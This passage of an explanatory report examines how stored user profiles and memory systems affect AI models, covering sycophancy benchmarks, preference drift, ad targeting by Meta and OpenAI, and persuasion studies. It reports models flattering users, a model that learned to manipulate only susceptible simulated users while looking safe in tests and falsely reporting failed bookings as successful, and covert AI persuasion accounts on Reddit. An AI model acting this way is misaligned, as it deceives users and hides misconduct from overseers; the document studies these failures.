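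Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems, argue for checking memory entries outside the agent. An agent told to finish a task will use whatever helps, and a user may let several agents read the same memory, including some that nobody has inspected. In their design, a separate language model compares each retrieved entry with the user's rules and the current request, and withholds unsuitable entries before the agent receives them. This reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agents less helpful. The filter can only pass or withhold an entry as a whole. If Marta's memory contained the entry "earns €1,900 a month since her back injury", a prospective landlord could learn both her income and her injury, or neither.

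### When to ask and when to guess

An agent that asked about every missing detail would save Marta little work. Gumbo, the assistant built on the General User Model, weighed the value of a suggestion against the cost of interrupting, and the same reasoning applies to questions. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost to the user of answering a question. Assuming the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask if

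p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes €2 worth of Marta's time and attention, and the guess about her budget has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Decision | Loss if wrong (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recipes to list first | €0.50 | €0.10 | Guess |
| Booking a room she can cancel | €5 | €1 | Guess |
| Booking a non-refundable room | €60 | €12 | Ask |

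The same guess from the profile is good enough for the recipes and the flexible room, but not for the non-refundable room. The agent should book that room without asking only if the chance of error is below 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%.

The rule fails if the agent is overconfident. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of error when the true chance is still 20%. It calculates an expected loss of €1.20, which is less than the €2 cost of asking, and books the room. Over 100 such bookings, it would save Marta €200 worth of questions and cost her €1,200 in unwanted rooms. The agent couldn't detect the problem by checking its arithmetic, because the error is in the probability it started with.

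An agent needs the most precise confidence estimates for expensive decisions. For the non-refundable room, it has to distinguish a guess that is 97% likely to be right from one that is 90% likely. ChatGPT's saved memories have no confidence scores, and the General User Model's scores were too unreliable to make this distinction. A developer could allow for this by having the agent assume a minimum chance of error for anything the user never stated. With a minimum of 10%, the expected loss on the room would be at least €6, so the agent would ask the user however confident it was.

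The rule is harder to apply to disclosure. Marta could put a price on a wasted hotel room, but not easily on her landlord learning about a suspended licence, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. For messages that contain health, legal or financial details, requiring her approval every time would be safer than relying on an estimate of L.

### Confirmation and irreversible actions

Developers can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. An agent can make a room reservation that the user can cancel, or save a message as a draft. Gumbo's developers ruled out irreversible actions. In the simulated services in *VitaBench 2.0*, placing an order and paying for it are separate steps, and the delivery tool comes with instructions to show the order and ask whether to pay.

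A confirmation step helps only if it shows the detail that the agent got wrong. When the agent recommended the 4.0 shop for the durian soup, it gave the shop's name, the dish, the price and a delivery time, which all looked fine, but it left out the rating. "Hotel near the airport, €60, non-refundable. Book it?" would let Marta reject the rate but would not reveal that the agent had excluded everything above €70. A better message would be "I only looked at hotels under €70 because I assumed you were on a tight budget. Should I include others?" Her answer could correct the profile as well as the booking. Without her answer, the software might record the cheap room as further evidence that money is tight, and an outsider who saw enough of the agent's choices could draw the same conclusion about her.

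Showing assumptions becomes harder as an agent gains more sources. Google's Personal Intelligence gives Gemini access to a user's other Google services, so Gemini could fill in a missing date or budget from thousands of items, some of them written by other people. A confirmation that listed every source would be too long to read, so the agent would have to pick out the assumptions that changed the result. Users might also specify in advance which memories an agent needs their approval to use. Goel and colleagues say a memory system should support this, but *HEAMS* has no test for it yet.

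## How stored profiles make assistants more agreeable and narrower

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A stored profile can trigger it even when the user's question contains no opinion. Suppose Marta once told her assistant that her hospital is always busier at a full moon. Many hospital staff believe this, although studies have mostly found no such effect. If she later asks whether the moon affects admissions, she should get the same answer as anyone else, but an assistant that has saved her remark may confirm her belief instead.

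Models are sycophantic even without profiles, so to isolate a profile's effect, researchers ask the same model the same question with and without the stored information and compare the answers. This comparison also shows whether the profile makes advice narrower.

### The same questions with and without a profile

The answer about GDP given to a retired police officer came from PRISK, the test described in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. The researchers questioned 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile, with up to three retrieved memories, and with both. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, mood and a stated preference. The memories were related to the question but contained nothing that helped answer it.

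| Average score, 13 models | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Includes options useful to the user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Stays balanced despite the user's views | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and a lower score means personal information changed the answers more. The profile caused most of the drop on all three measures, and adding memories made little further difference.

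The balance score comes from neutral questions on subjects where the profile records a view. One user liked holism, disliked reductionism and worried about a parent's addiction. When this user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assess the philosopher Patricia Churchland, a reductionist, the model called the family's situation a real-world example of why holistic thinking matters. GPT-5.4 told a user who disliked German Idealism that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog". When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile and asked again, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, which is good evidence that the stored preference was the cause.

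An answer can score low for balance without containing anything false, as when an assessment of Hegel is slanted to suit a pragmatist. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 50 for balance even with no profile, so the judging model was also marking them down for something other than tailoring to a profile. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini held up best, falling from 99.5 to 64.6, but it dropped to 20.3 when it also received memories.

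People who rated the answers hardly noticed the difference. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 5, answers to these questions averaged 3.9 when written without personal information and 3.8 when written with both kinds. A company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Fewer options

To measure narrowing, the PRISK team combined 50 user profiles with 100 open questions, such as how to earn extra income. They pooled the answers for all 50 users into one list per question and had a model mark which options would be useful to each person. The score is the share of those useful options that the person's own answers contained:

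recall = useful options offered / all useful options

For one user, 16 of the 39 listed options were useful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered seven of them, a recall of 44%. The score counts only options that would suit the person, so leaving out steakhouses when Marta asks where to eat doesn't lower it.

On the question about extra income, the profile made the assistant more likely to suggest online surveys and small digital tasks to users aged 22 or under, and selling crafts to women. It was less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor health, although consulting pays better and many of them could do it from home. The researchers tested 42 options against several attributes on this one question, so some differences may be due to chance. But the pattern resembles the stereotyping that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins, and here it would affect which opportunities a person hears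 about.

A short, well-chosen list can be better than a long one, and the usefulness ratings for these answers fell only from 4.6 to 4.3. But readers can't easily notice which options a list leaves out. Matz and colleagues found similar narrowing with summaries of real ChatGPT histories.

### Agreeing with someone who is in the wrong

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues from MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who each asked about 90 questions. They then gave five models a request for advice, along with either a student's conversations or a memory profile summarizing them. They adapted ten requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers of the forum had judged all ten people to be in the wrong, and the researchers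 counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint at this.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
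| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The students had not written these requests, so their profiles contained no opinion about the dispute for the models to agree with. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. Even unrelated, computer-generated conversations raised the rate by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the memory profile had more influence than the facts in the profile. A model may interpret such an instruction as a request to side with the user.

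Political explanations produced a different result. The students compared explanations of ten policy areas that the model wrote with and without access to their conversations, and rated how closely each matched their own views. Access made no difference on average. It improved the match only when the model had correctly worked out the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

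A larger study by Meta found a much smaller effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that invited agreement from a particular invented user. They labelled every claim in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify, and counted a reply as a failure only if it did not challenge a claim that deserved a challenge. Placing the user's one-paragraph profile just before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while a different person's profile barely changed it. The increase from the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

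The Meta test's 7 points and PRISK's fall of 56 with a profile probably differ mainly because the tests measure different things. PRISK lowers the score for any lean towards the user's taste, while the Meta test doesn't count agreement that is harmless or deserved. The Meta figure is therefore a better guide to whether a profile makes an assistant endorse things it should dispute, though the team invented the users and wrote the messages to provoke this failure.

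The increase also shrank, from 7 points to 2.4, when the researchers put a long conversation about maths and science between the profile and the message. Many products place the profile at the start of the conversation, so it may influence the first few answers most.

### How a remark becomes evidence

Memory software can make the problem worse through what it saves. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three products that developers use to add memory to an assistant. The team, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about a scientific, medical or moral question. They then asked models from five families the same question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with only what one of the products had saved.

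The measure starts from questions that the model answered correctly with no context, and gives the share on which it switched to the answer the user's misconception pointed to:

sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer now | correct answer without context)

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |
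| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |

GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly with no context, but with Mem0 it switched to a wrong answer on roughly 78 of them. That rate rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and reached 69.8% for Kimi K2.5. The effect on science and medicine was small. Models have learned many such facts well, but they could treat a note about the user's moral principles as a statement of which values to apply.

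The memories did more harm than the conversations they came from because the software had discarded the assistant's side of the exchange. In the moral cases, Mem0 saved an average of 1.3 short notes per conversation. Suppose Marta's assistant had replied that studies find no link between the moon and hospital admissions. A note reading "User says the ward is busier at full moon" would record her belief without the correction. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant push back against the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

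The same products helped when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, memories of a user who held the correct view corrected 72–87% of the answers, so the model was following the stored view whether it was true or false. The wording used to introduce the memories also affected sycophancy. With the same minimal prompt, models were sycophantic on 27.7% of moral questions when they received memories and 12.6% when they received the whole conversation. Introducing the whole conversation with the wording used for memories raised its rate to 21.4%.

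Retrieval adds to the problem because it selects entries that resemble the question. A question about the moon will bring up Marta's remark about the moon, whether or not the remark is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case, in which a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space after mentioning that they learned at school that it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly without memory, but only 56% to 63% when using any of seven memory systems.

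Better search would not solve this. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of the errors made with Mem0 and two similar systems came after the software had found the right memory. When the user's memory conflicted with the evidence, A-Mem, one of these systems, always retrieved both, but the model chose correctly only 26% of the time.

Stored preferences can also change a model's answer when open disagreement does not. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Writer, tested eight models on questions about company accounts. In one condition, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the input contained personal beliefs and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer. GPT-5.2 scored 87% both originally and after the contradiction, but 49% with the personal information. Gemini 3 Pro fell from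 83% to 71% after the contradiction and to 24% with the personal information. Neutral text of the same kind had little effect on either model.

Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception on a second set of tasks that required searching company filings. It scored 65% without the personal information and 66% with it, but 44% after an open contradiction. When the personal information came through a memory tool, its score fell to 54%, and it never acknowledged that the information had influenced its answers. Users may not realise that their profile can put the same pressure on an assistant as openly contradicting it. The researchers wrote the beliefs to conflict with each correct answer, so ordinary profiles would cause such errors far less often.

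Failure rates can be even higher in tests designed to find the worst cases. In *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), half of the 18 models gave sycophantic answers in about 98% or more of the test cases, and the best model, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. But *PersistBench* used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that provoked failure, and it counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. If attempts were independent, a model that failed 60% of attempts would fail 94% of cases (1 − 0.4³).

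### A preference the system made

So far the profile has contained something the user said. A profile can also come to record a preference the user never had, as in the following hypothetical example.

Marta likes lentil curry and mushroom risotto equally. Her assistant gives each dish a starting weight of 1. Every evening it suggests one dish, with a probability equal to that dish's share of the total weight. Marta cooks whatever it suggests, and the assistant adds 1 to that dish's weight. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

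On the first evening, each dish has a probability of 1/2. If the assistant picks lentils, the weights become 2 and 1, so lentils have a probability of 2/3 on the second evening. If it picks them again, risotto has a probability of only 1/4 on the third. The probability of lentils, lentils and then risotto is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The other two orders with two lentil dinners also have a probability of 1/12, so the chance of exactly two lentil dinners out of three is 1/4. The chances of none, one and three are 1/4 as well. In general, after n dinners, the probability of k lentil dinners is

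P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1 / (n + 1)

Every total from 0 to n is equally likely. Over many dinners, the share of lentils settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

After 100 dinners, there is a 42% chance that one dish accounts for at least 80 of them. If the assistant had tossed a fair coin each night, the chance would be about one in a billion. The pattern comes from a few early suggestions. If the first three dinners are lentils, the weights are 4 and 1, and the expected share of lentils in all later dinners is 80%. An analyst who saw 80 lentil dinners in Marta's records would still reasonably conclude that she preferred lentils, and the assistant would predict her next dinner well.

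A small real preference would grow in the same way. Suppose Marta accepted lentils 60% of the time they appeared and risotto 50% of the time, and a dish gained weight only when she accepted it. Lentils would eventually fill almost the whole menu, although she would have been happy to eat risotto nearly as often.

The software could detect the error if it recorded what it had suggested. Marta accepted lentils on all 80 evenings they appeared and risotto on all 20, so her acceptance rate for both is 100%. A log that contains only acceptances, such as "User often cooks lentils", doesn't show whether she prefers lentils or the assistant just suggests them more often. Occasionally ignoring the profile would also help. If the assistant chose at random one night in ten, the share of lentils would move back towards one half, though very slowly.

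### When the person changes

In the urn example, Marta's tastes stayed the same and only the profile changed. In practice, people may come to like what they are repeatedly offered. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when such changes in preference can benefit the system. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can score well by finding what people like, or by moving their preferences towards things that are easier to supply.

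The researchers proposed estimating such shifts before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new system. They defined a range of "safe" shifts, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalised recommenders whose predicted shifts fell outside it. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative shifts and still engaged users. With real people, the hard part would be establishing what their preferences would have been without the system.

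A later paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asks which preferences an assistant should serve if it can change them. Let r(x, θ) be the rating that a person with tastes θ gives to an outcome x. Two possible goals for the assistant are to maximise

Σ r(xₜ, θₜ), which uses the person's tastes at each moment, or

Σ r(xₜ, θ₀), which always uses their original tastes.

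Suppose Marta would rate risotto 6 out of 10 in each of the next two months. She would rate lentils 5 in the first month, but a month of eating them would raise her rating to 9. If each month is scored by her tastes at the time, two months of lentils score 5 + 9 = 14 and two months of risotto score 12. An assistant that maximises this total should serve lentils because eating them will change her tastes. If both months are scored by her original tastes, lentils score 10, so the assistant should serve risotto. Scoring by her original tastes would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop the assistant from helping her learn to enjoy something she would later be glad to have discovered.

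Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious. Marta could settle some cases by telling the assistant in advance which changes she wants, such as learning to like healthier food. A profile that lists only current preferences would not include those wishes.

### What happens when approval is the reward

In three public collections of people's judgments about which answer is better, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak evidence that people reward sycophancy. This is a common explanation for sycophancy because developers train models partly on judgments like these. In a collection from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35% of the time and less agreeable 25% of the time. In another, collected from people in five countries, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference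 for agreement also concerned true claims. But on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, people favoured the more agreeable answer to invalid claims about morals or relationships by 23 points.

Training a model on users' reactions may be riskier than training it on the judgments of paid reviewers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to win approval from users simulated by another language model, in settings such as therapy-style conversations, political questions and travel booking. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour when users wanted approval for it, and to report that bookings had succeeded when they had failed.

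In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An ordinary safety test would probably miss this, because most conversations would look fine. The model had no stored profiles of the users, but a profile would make susceptible people easier to recognise. Further safety training, and a second model that screened out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

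Later evidence suggests that developers can also reward agreement without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The gap was small, but it had grown steadily during training and appeared for all 20 qualities. The team had picked these qualities because they were likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 qualities chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered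 it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

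### Evidence from real people

Most of this research tests how models respond to invented users. Jain and colleagues used real histories, but the students in their study did not receive the models' advice, so they could not measure whether flattering advice changed anyone. Experiments on people have mostly tested sycophancy without stored profiles. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and more inclined to rely on the AI.

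*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer and compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, so that any difference would come from active affirmation rather than a lack of challenge. People who used the sycophantic assistant found dealing with others more effortful and less satisfying. Participants could also choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic assistants, but having the choice did not reduce the preference for sycophancy. A setting that lets users pick a more critical assistant will therefore do little for those who enjoy being agreed with.

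There is less direct evidence that a stored profile gradually changes the person it describes. The Coco user who took up quiz questions is a single case, and she may simply have discovered something useful. A convincing test would randomly assign people to assistants with and without memory for several months and measure their preferences outside the assistant. Deliberate persuasion using a profile has been easier to study because researchers know the message and the intended effect in advance.

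### What reduces sycophancy, and what it costs

An assistant that ignored the user's profile would avoid most of these failures but also lose the profile's benefits. The useful measure of a remedy is therefore how much helpful personalisation it removes.

| Remedy | Effect on sycophancy | Effect on helpful use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only close matches (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Failures fall from 88% to 14% | Failures rise from 20% to 97% |
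| Have another model select memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost none | Failures rise from 19% to 27% |
| Warn that memories may be wrong (Bensal and colleagues) | Moral questions: 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall falls from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Save the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Moral questions: 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall rises from 73.6% to 75.2% |
| Save a summary of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Moral questions: 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rises from 73.6% to 75.7% |

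The strict retrieval rule nearly eliminated sycophancy because it retrieved almost no memories. It admitted an entry only if its embedding was very similar to the question's, which excluded most useful entries. The agent ordering durian soup missed the rule about shop ratings in much the same way.

Instructions to the model have mixed effects. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When it had the full conversation, its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence rose by 32 points, but accuracy on tasks that needed personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points across the systems tested. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, because the model tended to keep the answer that memory had shaped. A more specific prompt can work better. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to write a prompt instructing models to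 sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. This prompt balanced safety and usefulness better than a general instruction to ignore memories.

PRISK tested a fix in which models considered whether they needed the personal information before answering. This stopped most irrelevant remarks but reduced narrowing and bias much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0 (99.4 without a profile). Its score for useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3 (71.3 without a profile), and its score for balance from 0.4 to 21.0 (55.1 without a profile). An assistant with this fix could look less personalised while the profile still shaped its advice. In the finance tests, a separate model that removed biased personal information raised GPT-5.2's score from 49% to 67%, still short of its original 87%.

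Changing what the software saves looks more promising than controlling the model afterwards, since it reduced sycophancy without lowering recall. The recall test consisted of questions about the contents of ten very long conversations, so it shows that the facts survived but doesn't show whether the advice was equally personal. Bensal and colleagues also tried these changes only on Mem0, and neither is ready for a product. Their summaries had no way to replace old information, so contradictions would build up. To make Mem0 save the assistant's replies, they relabelled them as the user's words, and the software then sometimes recorded a misconception and its correction as a single, contradictory user belief. They recommend keeping both positions and recording who held each. Marta's entry would then read "User believes the ward is busier at full moon; assistant replied that studies find no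 effect", and the assistant could take both into account in later answers.

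## Profiles used for advertising and persuasion

Advertising gives a third party, the business paying to influence what the user buys, an interest in the user's profile. Meta and OpenAI both now choose ads partly based on what people tell their assistants, though their rules differ. It is less clear how much using a profile makes a message more persuasive, and experiments have found effects ranging from apparently large to almost none.

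### Meta AI conversations as an advertising signal

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, videos and ads they see on its platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta's announcement, *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta compared such a chat to liking a page about hiking, but a conversation usually reveals more. Someone planning a hike might explain that they have just divorced, haven't exercised for years and can spend €200.

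Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Meta's revised policy covers the user's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions the user requests and any feedback. Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user. If a friend asked Meta AI what to buy Marta for her birthday, Meta could record the friend's description of her.

Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show people ads. In its announcement, Meta does not make the same promise about recommended posts. The list also leaves out debt, bereavement and break-ups, which some businesses would find useful to know about.

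Users can adjust their ad preferences, but *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the only way to keep their chats out of the system was to stop using Meta AI. If someone has not linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts, their chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect what they see on Facebook or Instagram. Meta initially excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025), so the change did not at first apply to Marta in Lyon.

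A working group at Japan's communications ministry questioned Meta and three other companies about these practices in 2026. According to the Japanese news report *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Meta confirmed that it uses chats with Meta AI for advertising if the user is 18 or over. Google said it did not use conversations with Gemini for targeted ads, and TikTok said it did not use AI conversations to personalise ads. LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, was matching ads to the question a user had just typed and considering whether to also use past conversations. It offered no way to opt out. All four companies said that refusing targeted ads does not automatically delete the data, and that they may keep using it for other purposes.

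Other businesses already sent Meta records of what people did on their websites and apps, which Meta used to choose ads. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (June 2026), Meta announced that it would also use these records to personalise feeds and its AI's responses. A purchase from an online shoe shop could therefore influence what Meta AI suggests, and the conversation that follows could influence later ads. Users can switch this personalisation off, but Gangwar (2026) points out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that Meta still collects the data.

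### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, see ads. OpenAI labels the ads and places them below ChatGPT's answer.

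*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how OpenAI chooses and introduces ads using programs that don't write ChatGPT's answers. The software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and looks for ads that match them. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests ads. Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant or break the rules, and then an auction sets the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

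According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system can always use the current conversation and general details such as location and language. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but no chats or memories.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | In feeds, not inside chats | Below answers and, in a test, while ChatGPT creates an image |
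| Sensitive subjects | Meta does not use chats about them to choose ads | OpenAI does not place ads near them |
| Under-18s | Meta told Japan's ministry it uses adults' chats | No ads on accounts that OpenAI identifies as a minor's |
| Ways to refuse | Stop using Meta AI | Switch off personalisation, buy Plus or Pro, or accept lower limits on the free plan |
| Regional limits | EU, UK and South Korea left out at first | No personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first |

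The two rules on sensitive subjects protect different things. Suppose Marta asked ChatGPT about back pain last week and asks about mattresses today. OpenAI's rule keeps ads out of the first conversation, but the help page does not say whether a memory of the back pain could help select a mattress ad in the second.

OpenAI's protection for children depends on user modelling. The company estimates a user's age from the age they gave and from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. A teenager whom the model mistakes for an adult could see ads.

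European users have more protection for now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 countries, including France, in late August. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalising their ads. But Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI was not yet offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so people there had nothing to agree to. If Marta used the free plan in Lyon, she would see ads matched to her current conversation.

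### When the assistant writes the context

In contextual advertising, the choice of ad depends on what is on the page, so a reader of an article about marathons sees an ad for running shoes. In behavioural advertising, the choice depends on the person, so someone who looked at running shoes yesterday sees the same ad today beside an article about gardening. The distinction is clear for an article because its author wrote it without knowing who would read it.

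ChatGPT may use a person's profile to write its replies, so the profile can influence ads matched to the conversation even when personalised ads are off. Suppose Marta switches personalised ads off but keeps memory on, and her profile contains an old note that money is tight. When she asks what to make for dinner, ChatGPT suggests cheap lentil dishes because of the note. An ad system that read the whole conversation, but not her profile, might then choose an ad for a discount grocer.

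OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem. Its help page lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals it can use when personalised ads are on. But the boundary is hard to maintain once the conversation continues. If Marta replies, "The second one, but where can I get lentils cheaply?", her own message now contains the inference about her budget, and the ad system could use it even if it ignored everything ChatGPT wrote. The same can happen in Europe to anyone who uses memory with non-personalised ads.

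A tester could measure this leakage by asking the same questions from two accounts, one with memory and one without, both with personalised ads turned off. If the accounts received consistently different ads, the profile would be reaching the ad system through the conversation.

### GPT-4 in debates with 900 people

Choosing an ad that matches someone's interests is different from changing what they think. Researchers have tested whether personal information helps a model change people's minds by having it argue with them and giving it that information in only some of the conversations.

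In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms in short online sessions. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

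GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the result converts to a probability as follows:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds is wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not detectably more or less persuasive than the human debaters, and having the facts did not detectably help the humans.

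The 81% reflects two changes at once, replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the facts, though news reports often treated it as the effect of personalisation. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. That difference is smaller, and a study of this size can estimate it only roughly.

### Tens of thousands of political conversations

In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and untailored political messages in a study of 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote the messages, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political details. The messages persuaded people, but the researchers detected no advantage for the tailored ones.

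*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study in which the models held conversations with participants. Its three experiments included 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalising the arguments made the models more persuasive, but by less than one point on that scale. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%.

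Those figures are percentages of the original effect. If an ordinary conversation moved people by 8 points, a 27% increase would add about 2 points and a 51% increase about 4. In the most successful prompt, the researchers told the model to give many facts and pieces of evidence. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

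These results conflict less than they appear to. The debate study found that GPT-4 with personal facts could beat a person, whereas the British study measured what the facts add to the same model. The model can also learn a good deal about a person from the conversation, without any profile. If Marta says she opposes a new road because of the noise outside her bedroom, the model can answer that objection, and knowing her age and education adds little. The digital-twin experiments also showed that the six facts are weak predictors.

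### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test personalised persuasion outside the laboratory. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and nobody on the forum knew that a model had written them.

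Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model read the author's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views. In the team's draft paper, personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Personalisation made little difference here too, although the profiles came from what people had written over time.

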